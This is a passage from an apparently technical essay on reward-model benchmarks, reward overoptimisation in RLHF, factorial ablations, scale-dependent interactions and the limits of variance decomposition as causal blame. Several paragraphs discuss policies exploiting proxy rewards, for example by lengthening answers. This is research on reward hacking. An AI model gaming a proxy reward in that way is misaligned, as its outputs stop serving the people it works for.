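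The link looks weaker for public reward models, which differ in many ways. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 such reward models. They devised a version of accuracy that ignores a misranking if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. Policy-gradient training is unlikely to make those answers more common. This version usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative.

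*R-Align* (2026) describes two reward models with comparable scores on three benchmarks. The paper used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy in the same set-up. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving in one and deteriorated sharply in the other. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used one training recipe with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest gave the best chatbot, but a higher RewardBench score did not always mean a better result. Training with the 7-billion-parameter model tended to raise the proxy reward by making answers longer.

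### Can better tests restore the link?

Part of the problem may be the benchmarks. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied this in mathematics, where answer correctness can stand in for gold reward. They fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve to the proxy and gold rewards, and defined the degree of overoptimisation, γ, as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the gold curve. A γ of zero means that the proxy tracks gold reward exactly.

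Among the reward models Kim and colleagues tested, γ predicted the final policy's performance well, with an r² above 0.7 for PPO. Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 model runs per reward model, so they tried 16 test designs that need less computation and checked how closely each one tracked γ. The r² ranged from about 0.01 to 0.94.

The worst design was RewardBench's design for mathematics, which pairs correct solutions written by people with incorrect ones written by GPT-4. The human solutions average 219 tokens, and rewriting them with a language model raises the average to 407, closer to the length of the incorrect solutions. A reward model can therefore score well on the original pairs by recognising style or length. The better designs used machine-written solutions on both sides, drew them from many language models, and compared several solutions to each problem. *Personalized RewardBench*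 (2026) makes a similar case for tests of individual users' preferences, reporting that its scores track best-of-N and PPO results much better than other benchmarks' scores do.

So a low correlation between benchmark accuracy and the final policy's quality is partly due to the test. But the improvement that Kim and colleagues report is probably somewhat too large. They compared 16 designs on at most 14 reward models, and on only nine or ten for PPO, so some of the best design's lead may be due to chance. They also extended the work to programming and safety, but only with best-of-N.

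Even a better test of a reward model has to suit the optimiser. One scoring method gave credit only if every correct solution to a problem outscored every incorrect one, while another gave credit for each correctly ranked pair. The stricter method predicted best-of-N results well but PPO results less well. A test design with an r² close to 0.9 for γ reached only 0.74 for PPO, while the best design reached more than 0.83. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to best-of-N depending on a precise ranking and PPO on a stable training signal.

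## Factorial ablations, and interactions that depend on the scale of measurement

Developers usually test what a component contributes by running an ablation, in which they change that component, leave everything else alone and measure the difference. But if the optimiser affects which of two reward models is better, the result of ablating the reward model depends on which optimiser the developers used. To find out whether it does, they have to change the reward model and the optimiser together as well as separately.

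### Running every combination

A factorial design runs every combination of the chosen settings. With two settings each for the optimiser, the reward model and the preference data, this takes eight runs. Changing one factor at a time takes only four, a baseline and three runs with a single change. The difference between the baseline and the run with all three changes equals

three separate effects + three pairwise interaction contrasts + one three-way contrast.

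Each pairwise contrast holds the remaining factor at its baseline. The three-way contrast measures how much a pairwise contrast changes when the remaining factor is changed from its baseline. A one-at-a-time design gives the three separate effects but no information about the three pairwise contrasts or the three-way contrast.

Ivison and colleagues published one such set of eight PPO runs. They increased the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters, replaced its UltraFeedback training data with the larger mixture, and added mathematics and coding prompts to the policy's training prompts. The baseline policy scored 53.0 on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark. The larger reward model alone raised the score by 5.0 points, the mixture alone lowered it by 2.0 and the new prompts alone raised it by 1.5, so adding the separate effects predicts 57.5. The run with all three changes scored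 52.0. The pairwise contrasts were −4.5, −3.0 and −2.0, and the three-way contrast was +4.0.

These numbers are more useful for illustrating the arithmetic than as evidence for the interactions. Every GSM8K score in the paper is a multiple of half a point, which is consistent with a test set of 200 questions. If so, the standard error of a single score is about 3.5 points, although some of this error cancels in comparisons between runs tested on the same questions.

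Taking logarithms does not always make separately measured effects add up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports how much computing power several improvements saved in training small language models. The largest savings, from better normalisation and better training algorithms, were each less than twofold. Multiplying the separate savings predicts a 21.7-fold gain over an older type of network, but the combined improvements gave only a 7.9-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, the combined effect was about two-thirds of the sum of the separate effects. A single run with everything changed was enough to reveal the shortfall, but finding out which improvements overlapped would require testing more combinations.

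In a two-by-two experiment, measuring an interaction also takes four times as many runs as measuring an average effect to the same precision. Suppose each combination has n independent runs and the variance between runs is σ². The average effect of a factor, taken over both settings of the other, has an error variance of σ²/n, while the interaction contrast has an error variance of 4σ²/n.

### When a change of scale removes an interaction

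Even a precise contrast may depend on how the outcome is measured. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver travelling 100 km. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, whereas going from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. The initial speed and the increase are additive if the outcome is speed, but they interact if the outcome is travel time.

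Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem for memory research. Experimenters measure how often people recall something but want to know how much information those people have stored. They can often assume only that more stored information means better recall. An interaction in recall then shows an interaction in stored information only if it remains under every strictly increasing rescaling, which keeps outcomes in the same order but may change the gaps between them. Researchers who use benchmark scores to study a policy's quality face much the same problem.

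An interaction in a two-by-two table is removable if each factor's effect keeps its direction when the other factor changes, because some strictly increasing rescaling of the outcome then makes the effects add. If either effect reverses, the interaction is nonremovable, because a rescaling that preserves order cannot turn a fall into a rise. Both factors need to be checked, because the two lines on a graph may cross when one factor is on the horizontal axis but not when the other is.

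In an in-between case, a factor has no effect at one setting of the other factor and some effect at the other setting. Rescaling keeps equal outcomes equal and unequal outcomes unequal, so it cannot remove the interaction. Loftus therefore grouped these interactions with the reversals. Wagenmakers and colleagues call them borderline nonremovable, because in an experiment the classification depends on evidence that an effect is exactly zero.

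In the made-up example of search strength and reward-model accuracy, failure was 2 at the baseline, 3 with strong search, 4 with a poor reward model and 12 with both. The contrast was 7, but each change increased failure with or without the other, so the interaction is removable. Relabelling 12 as 5 and leaving the other values unchanged removes it. Subtracting 12/7 from every value and taking logarithms also removes it and looks less arbitrary. This works because, after the subtraction, strong search multiplies failure by 4.5 with either reward model.

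Removing the interaction does not determine how much blame each cause deserves. Any rescaling that sends 2, 3, 4 and 12 to 0, x, y and x + y, with 0 < x < y, makes this table additive. Search's share of the blame is then x/(x + y), which can take any value between zero and one half.

*Buy three but get only two* claims in its title that the smallest effect in a two-by-two analysis is always uninterpretable. This claim leads to a check for whether an interaction is removable. A factor's two separate effects are its average effect plus and minus half the interaction contrast, so they have the same sign only if the average effect is larger in size than half the contrast. The interaction is therefore removable exactly when half the contrast is smaller in size than both average effects. In the made-up example, half the contrast is 3.5 and the average effects are 4.5 for search and 5.5 for the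 reward model, so the interaction is removable.

A removable interaction can be informative if we know something about the scale. Loftus considers measures that level off, so that each improvement in the underlying quantity adds less to the score than the one before. If the gap between two conditions is wider where scores are higher, the underlying gap must be wider there too, because each point near the top represents a larger improvement. This reasoning fails for an S-shaped relationship, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

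### Classifying the mechanisms

In the noise example, best-of-N loses the following amounts of gold reward relative to a perfect proxy.

| | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| N = 4 | 0.109 | 0.301 |
| N = 100 | 0.265 | 0.734 |

The interaction contrast is 0.277, but the loss is the product of a factor that depends on N and one that depends on s, so its logarithm is exactly additive. Raising N from 4 to 100 multiplies the loss by 2.44 at either noise level, and doubling s multiplies it by 2.77 at either N.

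The formula holds for every N and s, not just for four combinations, so the logarithm is essentially the only scale on which the causes are always additive. On that scale, search accounts for 47% of the increase from 0.109 to 0.734 and noise for 53%. These percentages are shares of the logarithm of a 6.8-fold increase, so they do not divide the 0.626 points of lost gold reward between search and noise.

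The same mechanism gives a borderline interaction when the baseline is N = 1 or s = 0. If s = 0, for example, search causes no loss at any N, and no rescaling can make that zero effect equal to the effect of search at s = 1. Whether rescaling can remove the interaction therefore depends on the settings compared as well as on the mechanism. The exploit example also changes class with the settings compared. Increasing N from 10 to 100 raises gold reward with both the perfect and the exploitable reward model, but increasing it from 100 to 1,000 raises gold reward with the perfect model and lowers it with the exploitable one.

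The table classifies these and other examples from earlier sections and gives the effect of one change at each setting of the other factor. In the removable cases, the other factor's effect also keeps the same direction whether or not the change is made.

| Change | Other factor | Two effects | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| N from 4 to 100, on loss | Noise s = 0.5 or 1 | +0.156, +0.433 | Removable |
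| N from 1 to 100, on loss | Noise s = 0 or 1 | 0, +0.734 | Borderline |
| N from 10 to 100, on gold reward | Perfect or exploitable reward model | +0.97, +0.32 | Removable |
| N from 100 to 1,000, on gold reward | Perfect or exploitable reward model | +0.73, −3.76 | Nonremovable |
| KL budget from 2 to 8 nats, on the ceiling | 300 or 300,000 comparisons | 0, +2.00 | Borderline |
| Rare outputs from 1% to 60%, on mean error | Better or worse reward model | +0.236, +0.531 | Removable |
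| Adding a χ² penalty, on gold reward | Reward model wrong or right | +0.48, −0.48 | Nonremovable |
| Best-of-10 to policy gradient, on gold reward | Reward model A or B | −0.41, +0.90 | Nonremovable |

If the scarcer of search and data limits the gain, changing the scale of measurement cannot remove any interaction between them. When search is the limit in all four cells, data has no effect and the causes are trivially additive, and the same goes for search when data is always the limit. When the table spans both regimes, one factor has no effect at one setting of the other factor and some effect at the other setting. Real systems probably have a smooth transition instead of a sharp minimum, though. Extra search might then add 0.01 when data is scarce, and the interaction would be removable. An experiment could hardly distinguish such a small effect from no effect.

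*Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007), drawing mostly on epidemiology, describes reversals as relatively rare. Wagenmakers and colleagues also found few in psychology. Of 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of a journal on ageing, they classed only four as nonremovable, two of them by eye because the articles did not report all the necessary tests. In overoptimisation, reversals are to be expected, because the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning peak at different distances from the starting policy for different reward models. Between two peaks, more search lowers gold reward with one reward model and raises it with the other.

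The rule about rescaling applies to the averages in the table, not to the rewards of individual outputs. Valuing individual outputs differently changes the averages and may remove a reversal. Suppose that only outputs with a gold reward above 3 are useful and that all others are easy to discard. With the exploitable reward model, raising N from 100 to 1,000 increases the chance of a useful output from 11% to 27%, even though average gold reward falls from 1.79 to −1.97. With the perfect reward model, the chance rises from 13% to 74%. More search helps with both reward models by this measure, so rescaling the chance of success can remove the interaction.

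### Reward-model size and preference data

The runs by Ivison and colleagues show that the class of an interaction can depend on the outcome measured. The table gives four measures for each combination of reward-model size and data. For best-of-16, the reward model chose among sixteen responses from the starting policy, and the score is an average over benchmarks that require longer answers. The last two columns describe policies trained with PPO on UltraFeedback prompts, and the overall average covers eleven benchmarks.

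| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | Overall after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

On RewardBench, moving to 70 billion parameters adds 12.6 points with UltraFeedback but subtracts 5.9 with the mixture. Because the effect of size changes sign, no rescaling of RewardBench scores can make size and data additive. Someone who looked only at the effect of the mixture would miss this sign change, because the mixture improves the score at both sizes.

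The effect of size reverses on all five parts of RewardBench, although in one part the negative effect is only 0.2 points. The effect of the data also reverses on the two chat parts and the reasoning part. On reasoning, the mixture adds 13.1 points to the smaller model's score and subtracts 8.9 from the larger one's. Ivison and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that noisy programming data in the mixture may do more harm to the larger model, which has more capacity to fit it.

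The best-of-16 results have a different pattern. The larger reward model is better with both datasets, by 4.2 and 2.3 points. The mixture adds 1.4 points at the smaller size and subtracts 0.5 at the larger. This comparison is cleaner than most because every reward model scored the same responses, but half a point is little evidence of a reversal when each reward model was trained only once.

After PPO, the larger reward model adds 5.0 points on GSM8K without the mixture and 0.5 with it, and 0.6 and 0.2 points overall. The mixture lowers both scores at both reward-model sizes. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that a monotone rescaling of each score could remove its interaction. If GSM8K accuracy also levels off as mathematical ability rises, the interaction in accuracy implies an interaction in ability, because the larger gap occurs at the higher scores. But accuracy near 50% may well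 lie on the steep part of an S-shaped curve, where that argument doesn't work.

The mixture raises RewardBench scores but lowers the overall PPO average at both sizes. A higher RewardBench score therefore does not always come with better final performance in these runs, and the reversal on RewardBench does not imply a reversal in policy quality.

Ivison and colleagues used a KL penalty weight of 0.0325 with the 70-billion-parameter reward models and 0.05 with the smaller ones. They therefore changed the optimiser along with the reward model, so the effect of size on the PPO results isn't purely an effect of the reward model. They chose different weights because pilot experiments showed that a weaker penalty helped with the larger reward models but not with the smaller ones, which is itself an interaction between optimiser and reward model. Experimenters can use the same penalty throughout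 to measure the effect of changing the reward model alone, or tune it separately for each reward model to compare the best that each can do.

Identical optimiser settings do not guarantee equal optimisation. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes a factorial experiment in which the researchers edited how highly a reward model scores features such as headers. They trained the policies with RLOO, which does not standardise the differences between scores, so a reward model whose scores are more spread out for a given prompt gives the policy a higher effective learning rate. The researchers repeated the factorial runs for three of the six parent models in their first batch, using a separate reward scale for each reward model. Without such a correction, part of the apparent effect of an edit could come from faster training.

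### Does the ranking of causes survive?

Ivison and colleagues rank preference data as the most important of their pipeline's four components, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts for policy training. They based this ranking on the gains from improving each component in turn, and the factorial parts of their results allow a partial check of it.

Data still has the largest effect on the overall averages. Among the five datasets tested with both algorithms, the average ranges from 54.7 to 61.0 with DPO and from 55.9 to 62.2 with PPO, a difference of 6.3 points in both cases. Switching from DPO to PPO raises the average by 0.1 to 1.2 points.

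A single rescaling of the scores can remove the interaction between algorithm and data in these averages for all five datasets, because the intervals from the DPO score to the PPO score do not overlap and can therefore be made the same length. The same is not true of the individual categories. In truthfulness, PPO scores 2.0 to 8.0 points lower than DPO on four datasets but 2.2 points higher on UltraFeedback. The average difference of −2.5 would mislead anyone using UltraFeedback, the dataset the paper recommends.

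The ranking of algorithm and reward model is much less certain, because it depends on both the benchmark and the data. With UltraFeedback, PPO adds 1.2 points to the overall average and the larger reward model adds another 0.6. On GSM8K, the larger reward model adds 5.0 points, whereas Ivison and colleagues put PPO's advantage in mathematics at up to 2.5. With the mixture, the larger reward model adds only 0.5.

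In the safety category, the algorithm can matter as much as the data. Switching from DPO to PPO on Chatbot Arena data adds 12.1 points, and then switching the data to UltraFeedback adds another 12.4. The untrained policy scored 91.8, so PPO's advantage here was that it lowered the score less. Most of the other datasets lowered the score little or not at all with either algorithm, so PPO had little loss to prevent.

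The prompts come last because changing them brought no overall improvement, but changing them can still do harm. With the larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback, the mixed prompts lowered the overall average of the Llama 2 policy by 0.4 points and that of a Llama 3 policy by 6.9. The Llama 3 policy's reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. The Llama 3 result may come from one failed run, but if it is real, the prompts changed the overall average in that setting more than the algorithm ever did.

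*RewardBench 2* (2025) gives further reason to doubt that the reward model has a fixed rank among the causes of proxy failure. It used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 policy with a range of reward models. At the low end, higher benchmark scores went with better policies, but matched reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced similarly good policies, about as good as one trained with DPO. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model had a different base model from the policy or was trained on different prompts. Comparing only decent, well-matched reward models would therefore suggest that the choice hardly matters.

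The ranking is also based on benchmark scores rather than gold reward. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 as a judge, and the UltraFeedback reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences. When Ivison and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising while GSM8K scores fell. With longer training, scores on a test of instruction following peaked after half a pass through the prompts, GSM8K scores peaked after one pass, and AlpacaEval 2 scores kept improving. Whether more search raised or lowered scores therefore depended on the benchmark. The study's main policies were built on Llama 2, a model from 2023, so the effect sizes may be a poor guide to current systems.

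### Telling a reversal from noise

With one run per combination, an interaction can't be distinguished from random variation between runs, since both are departures from additivity. Ivison and colleagues report that PPO's average advantage over DPO is significant at the 5% level in a paired t-test. A test of this kind on the five differences in overall average gives a p-value of about 0.04. It treats variation in PPO's advantage between datasets as noise, so the result is evidence that PPO is better on average over datasets like these, but it cannot show whether the advantage really differs between them. Berrington de González and Cox describe the same situation in medical trials, where the interaction between treatment and hospital has to serve as the estimate of error if there is no replication within each hospital.

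The paper reports two overall averages, 62.2 and 61.7, for what it describes as the same PPO set-up. If these are independent runs, the standard deviation is roughly 0.35 for a single run and about 0.7 for a contrast between four single runs. The contrast between reward-model size and data in the overall average is only −0.4. One pair of runs is a poor basis for estimating noise, but it gives no reason to think this contrast is more than noise.

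To establish a reversal, experimenters need evidence both that an effect is positive at one setting and that it is negative at the other. A large contrast between the two effects is not enough. For example, the 12.2-point contrast in the safety scores counts as a reversal only because PPO scored 0.1 points lower than DPO with UltraFeedback. The true effect there could easily be slightly positive, which would make the interaction removable. If experimenters require each effect to pass its own one-sided test at the 5% level, the chance of falsely reporting a reversal for that factor is at most 5%.

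A more general test starts by assuming that the interaction is removable. For a two-by-two table, the experimenters find the four means that best fit the data without any reversal, and measure how far the observed means are from them. They then simulate many experiments in which the fitted means are true and the noise between runs is as large as in the data. If few simulated experiments fit as badly as the real one, the interaction is probably nonremovable. A good fit does not prove that the interaction is removable, because a small experiment may fail to detect a real reversal.

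No such test can establish a borderline interaction, which requires an effect of exactly zero. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that this is a particular problem when a task is so hard or so easy that almost everyone gets the same score, because real differences are then very hard to detect. They note that Bayesian methods can measure the evidence for a zero effect, but a mathematical proof can establish that the effect is exactly zero. Shi and colleagues proved that DPO and two-stage RLHF perform equally well under ideal conditions when both model classes are rich enough. This rules out a small remaining difference, so their example is nonremovable.

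### Scales with a practical meaning

Berrington de González and Cox point out that anyone who counts only reversals as interactions will overlook important ones. They argue that a scale should above all be easy to interpret, and that removing an interaction does not justify using a scale nobody understands.

One of their examples is a study of lung cancer. Compared with people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, the risk was 21.7 times as high for smokers, 10.2 times as high for people exposed to asbestos, and 43.1 times as high for those with both risk factors. Adding the two separate increases gives a predicted combined ratio of 30.9, and multiplying the two ratios gives 221. The observed combined risk was significantly below the multiplicative prediction but not significantly above the additive one.

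The researchers wanted to know whether people exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking. That depends on how many cases of cancer the help would prevent, so the additive scale was the relevant one. There was no clear interaction on that scale, which suggested that a special programme was unnecessary. A large additive interaction would have been a reason for such a programme, even if taking logarithms removed it.

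Choosing a scale after seeing the results is risky, because the sign of an interaction can differ between familiar scales. Grossmann (2025), in *The Problem with Interactions*, imagines an experiment with a success rate of 60% at the baseline, 80% after one change and 30% after another. With no interaction, the success rate after both changes would be 50% if their effects on the rate add, 40% if those effects multiply, and 53% if their effects on the odds of success multiply. An observed rate of 50% would therefore be no interaction on the first scale, a positive interaction on the second and a negative one on the third.

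For a developer deciding whether to improve a reward model, the size of the loss usually matters more than its logarithm. In the noise example, reducing s from 1 to 0.5 removes 64% of the loss at any N, but this raises gold reward by 0.19 at N = 4 and by 0.47 at N = 100. A developer who needs a gain of at least 0.3 to justify the better reward model should therefore use it for the strong search but not for the weak one. The decision depends on the interaction, even though taking the logarithm of the loss removes it.

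Gold reward also has a meaningful scale when it comes from a Bradley–Terry model that fits people's choices. A one-point lead then means the same odds of being preferred, whether both answers are poor or excellent. A nonlinear transformation of the scale would destroy that property. But the scale reflects how often people prefer an answer, which can differ from how much better it is for them. Nearly everyone may prefer the correct spelling of a word in an otherwise identical answer, while people disagree about which of two medical treatments to recommend. Developers who care about an answer's consequences need a measure of them, and an interaction in gold reward may be larger, smaller or absent on that measure.

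## What a variance decomposition says, and why its shares are not blame

A factorial experiment can also supply the data for an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which does give each cause a percentage. The percentage is a share of the outcome's variance, which measures how much the runs differ, so it explains why some runs failed worse than others. People often read it as a share of the blame for a bad run, but the noise example shows that the two can be very different.

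### Splitting the spread

Imagine drawing one run at random from a stated population of runs. Let Y be its outcome, for instance the loss of gold reward, and μ the average outcome over the population. Let X₁ be the run's search strength and X₂ its reward-model error, and suppose that the two vary independently. The main effect of a search setting is the average outcome at that setting minus μ, and the main effect of an error level is the average outcome at that level minus μ. Whatever these leave unexplained is the interaction:

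Y = μ + main effect of X₁ + main effect of X₂ + interaction.

Because X₁ and X₂ are independent, the last three terms are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of Y:

Var(Y) = V₁ + V₂ + V₁₂.

In a two-by-two table with equally common cells, V₁ and V₂ are each a quarter of the square of the corresponding factor's average effect, and V₁₂ is a sixteenth of the square of the interaction contrast. With three factors there are seven terms: three main effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. Random variation between runs can count as another factor with its own share of the variance.

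Researchers who study computer models usually report the results as Sobol' indices, which Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, set out in detail. Each factor has two of them:

first-order index: Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

total index: Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all factors except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y).

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average outcome at a given setting of Xᵢ. With two factors, S₁ is V₁/Var(Y) and T₁ is (V₁ + V₁₂)/Var(Y). The first-order index is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if every run used the same setting of Xᵢ, chosen at random from the population. The total index is the average fraction that would remain if every other factor were held constant. First-order indices add up to at most 1 and total indices to at least 1, because the total indices count an interaction once for each factor involved. A total index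 near zero means the factor made little difference anywhere in the population, but a factor that did make a difference can still have a first-order index near zero, because effects in opposite directions can cancel.

### The split for a product

In the noise example, the loss is U × V, where U = a_N is the search factor and V = 1 − 1/√(1 + s²) is the reward-model factor. Let their means be u and v. Then

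UV − uv = v(U − u) + u(V − v) + (U − u)(V − v).

The first term on the right is the main effect of search and the second is the main effect of error. The third averages zero at every value of U and at every value of V, so it is the interaction. The three variances are v²Var(U), u²Var(V) and Var(U)·Var(V). Dividing each by u²v² gives the ratio

search : error : interaction = c_U² : c_V² : c_U²·c_V²,

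where c is the standard deviation of a factor divided by its mean. The shares therefore depend entirely on how widely the population spreads each factor relative to its mean.

The table applies this to three surveys of the noise example, each with four equally common combinations of N and s.

| N | s | Search | Error | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 100 | 0.5 or 1 | 40% | 51% | 9% |
| 50 or 100 | 0.5 or 1 | 1% | 98% | 0.3% |
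| 4 or 100 | 0.9 or 1 | 97% | 2% | 0.4% |

In the first survey, c is 0.42 for search and 0.47 for error. Their squares are 0.175 and 0.221, and the product of the squares is 0.039. These three values give the shares in the top row. The total indices are 0.49 for search and 0.60 for error.

The worst run is the same in all three surveys. It has N = 100 and s = 1, and it loses 0.73 of gold reward. Someone who took the variance shares as blame would attribute 40%, 1% or 97% of that loss to search, depending on the survey, although the same law produced the run each time and the surveys differ only in their other runs.

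The interaction share is nearly zero in the second and third surveys, even though the loss is still a product and the causes are no closer to being additive. The share is small because a product looks almost like a sum when one factor barely varies.

Shares of variance also differ from shares of a difference in loss, because variance is calculated from squared effects. On the logarithmic scale, search accounts for 47% of the increase in loss from the best run to the worst in the first survey, but 43% of the variance. Squaring inflates the share of whichever cause has the larger effect, and the distortion grows as the effects become more unequal.

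### Lewontin's argument

The classic criticism of reading variance shares as causal shares comes from genetics. The heritability of a trait is the share of its variance in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, argued that a trait could have a heritability of 1 and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. He was responding to a dispute in the early 1970s about the heritability of IQ, in which many people took high heritability to mean that changing the environment would achieve little.

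Lewontin starts with a single outcome, a wall built by two men. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, he says it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Analysis of variance avoids this difficulty by dividing up deviations from a population's average instead of a single outcome. The result depends on who is in the population, and Lewontin calls this a local analysis.

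Lewontin argues that we need to know the norm of reaction instead, which gives the trait that each genotype would develop in each environment. The curves of gold reward that Gao and colleagues fitted are norms of reaction, with a reward model in place of the genotype and distance from the starting policy in place of the environment.

Averaging over a population of runs can hide the effects shown in these curves. In the exploit example, raising N from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73 to gold reward with the perfect reward model and subtracts 3.76 with the exploitable one. If a population is split equally between the two values of N, and about 16% of runs at each value use the exploitable model, the gains and losses cancel and the first-order index of search is zero. An analyst who reported only main effects would conclude that search did not matter, even though it changes average gold reward with both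 reward models. The total index of search, which includes interactions, is 0.37. Search would seem harmful on average if more of the runs used the exploitable model, and beneficial if fewer did.

A factor may therefore have a small variance share because it has little effect at any setting, because its effects cancel, or because it did not vary much. Lewontin stresses that the analysis cannot distinguish a weak cause from one that happened to be nearly constant, though the difference is crucial in practice.

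He also warns that removing a source of variation need not reduce the total. In the first survey of the noise example, search has a 40% share of the total variance of 0.054. That source disappears if everyone uses the same N. The variance then falls to 0.009 if they all use N = 4, but rises slightly, to 0.055, if they all use N = 100, because differences between reward models matter more under strong search. The reduction is 40% only as an average over the two choices.

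Lewontin allows an exception when the causes are additive. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, and the analysis can estimate it from any population. He doubts that this is common. In data on larval survival in one fruit fly species at three temperatures, the curves for many genotypes crossed. He also doesn't accept a small measured interaction as proof of additivity, because the measured interaction tends to be too small when a population covers a narrow range of conditions, as happens in the second and third surveys.

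Even when causes add perfectly, their shares of the variance depend on the population. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, illustrates this with invented plant heights in which fertiliser and breed do not interact. Average height is 80, 50 and 20 for the three fertilisers and 55, 50 and 45 for the three breeds. The gap between the best and worst fertiliser is six times the gap between the best and worst breed, so fertiliser accounts for 36 times as much of the variance as breed, or about 97% of the total.

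However, a farmer who can afford only one improvement should not automatically choose fertiliser. The farm uses all three fertilisers and all three breeds in equal parts. If the choice is between using somewhat more of the best fertiliser, which adds 3 units to average height, and switching entirely to the best breed, which adds 5, the breed is the better buy. With some other pair of options, fertiliser would be better.

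Northcott proposes measuring a cause's strength as the outcome with the cause minus the outcome with a stated alternative, keeping background conditions the same. For the worst run in the noise example, reducing N from 100 to 4 saves 0.43 of gold reward, and reducing it to 50 saves 0.08. Reducing s from 1 to 0.5 saves 0.47, and reducing it to 0.9 saves 0.09. The two causes are therefore almost equally strong if the large changes are available. Error's share is 98% in the second survey because that survey compared N = 100 only with N = 50.

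*Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006) considers trying to rescue ANOVA by running it on a larger population of all possible mixes of fertiliser and breed. The objection is that this still gives one verdict for all purposes, when the right answer depends on the choice the farmer faces.

### What the shares are good for

Lewontin concludes that the simple analysis of variance is useless in human genetics. Several philosophers think he went too far. In *Heritability and Causality*, Sesardic (1993) argues that critics have greatly exaggerated the difficulties caused by dependence on the population, by interaction and by correlation between genes and environment, and that none is a fundamental obstacle to genetic explanations.

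In a more recent defence, *Heritability and Etiology*, Egeland (2023) argues that heritability can provide causal information about how much of the variance in a population is due to genetic variance. Egeland agrees that it makes no sense to divide up one person's weight this way and say that 50 of their 70 kilograms are due to genes and 20 to environment. Scientists usually infer causes from association, from whether changing one thing would change another, and from what would have happened otherwise. A nonzero heritability typically meets all three tests, provided that interaction and correlation are not large, so it makes a causal link more probable even if nobody knows the mechanism.

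The defence is reasonable, but it helps less with proxy failure than with genetics. Developers set the optimiser and the reward model themselves, so they can usually change each one and see that it has an effect. They want a percentage to measure how much each contributes, but Egeland's argument concerns whether a causal link exists.

*On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective* gives *causal* a precise meaning by using equations that represent what would happen if someone intervened on each variable. In the standard model, with neither interaction nor correlation, heritability reflects the causal effect of eliminating genetic differences. The corresponding intervention for a laboratory is standardising one part of the pipeline. If the laboratory wants more predictable results, variance is the right outcome to study, and in an additive system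 it is clear what to standardise. Where causes interact, the laboratory also has to specify which setting it would standardise on, as the choice between N = 4 and N = 100 showed.

Northcott accepts that a supplier who needs plants of uniform height might care about variance, but he objects that people more often care about the level of the outcome. The same is true of overoptimisation, because a laboratory could eliminate the variance between its runs by making them all equally bad.

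The philosopher Elliott Sober, whom Northcott quotes, concluded from such cases that science has no single way to apportion causal responsibility. Northcott thinks one definition of causal strength can cover them all if it specifies the alternative each cause is compared with. For a corn plant 145 cm tall, genes have a strength of 145 cm compared with no genes, and the environment has the same strength compared with one in which nothing grows. Both strengths are meaningful, but they add up to twice the plant's height, so they are not shares of it.

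Naming a factor also does not show which of its properties caused the variation. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's own examples for blurring the difference between effects and measurable factors, which obscures how hard it is to get from one to the other. If half of the variance in gold reward were associated with which of ten reward models the developers used, we still would not know whether the models' size, their training data or some peculiarity of their scores was responsible.

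### When the causes go together

All of this assumes that the factors vary independently. Experimenters can ensure that by running every combination equally often, but in existing runs the causes tend to be correlated. Ivison and colleagues, for example, used a weaker KL penalty with their larger reward model. Data quality and reward-model error are also correlated, because the reward model learns from the data.

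Correlation breaks the split even when the effects are additive. If Y = A + B, then

Var(Y) = Var(A) + Var(B) + 2·Cov(A, B),

and the covariance term belongs to both causes. A thought experiment by Jencks and colleagues, which Egeland recounts, shows why it matters who gets the credit. In an imaginary society, schools refuse to admit children with red hair, who then do badly on tests. Genes for red hair predict low scores, so a naive analysis would find a genetic influence on ability, though most people would say that discrimination caused the low scores.

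For a case closer to reward models, suppose N is fixed, the loss rises in proportion to reward-model error, and data quality affects the loss only through that error. Error and data quality are jointly normal, with a correlation of −0.8. The Sobol' indices then have the following values.

| | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model error | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Data quality | 0.64 | 0 |

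The first-order indices now add up to 1.64 and the total indices to 0.36, so they no longer divide the variance into parts. Each index still has a meaning. For example, data quality predicts 64% of the variance on its own and adds nothing once we know the error.

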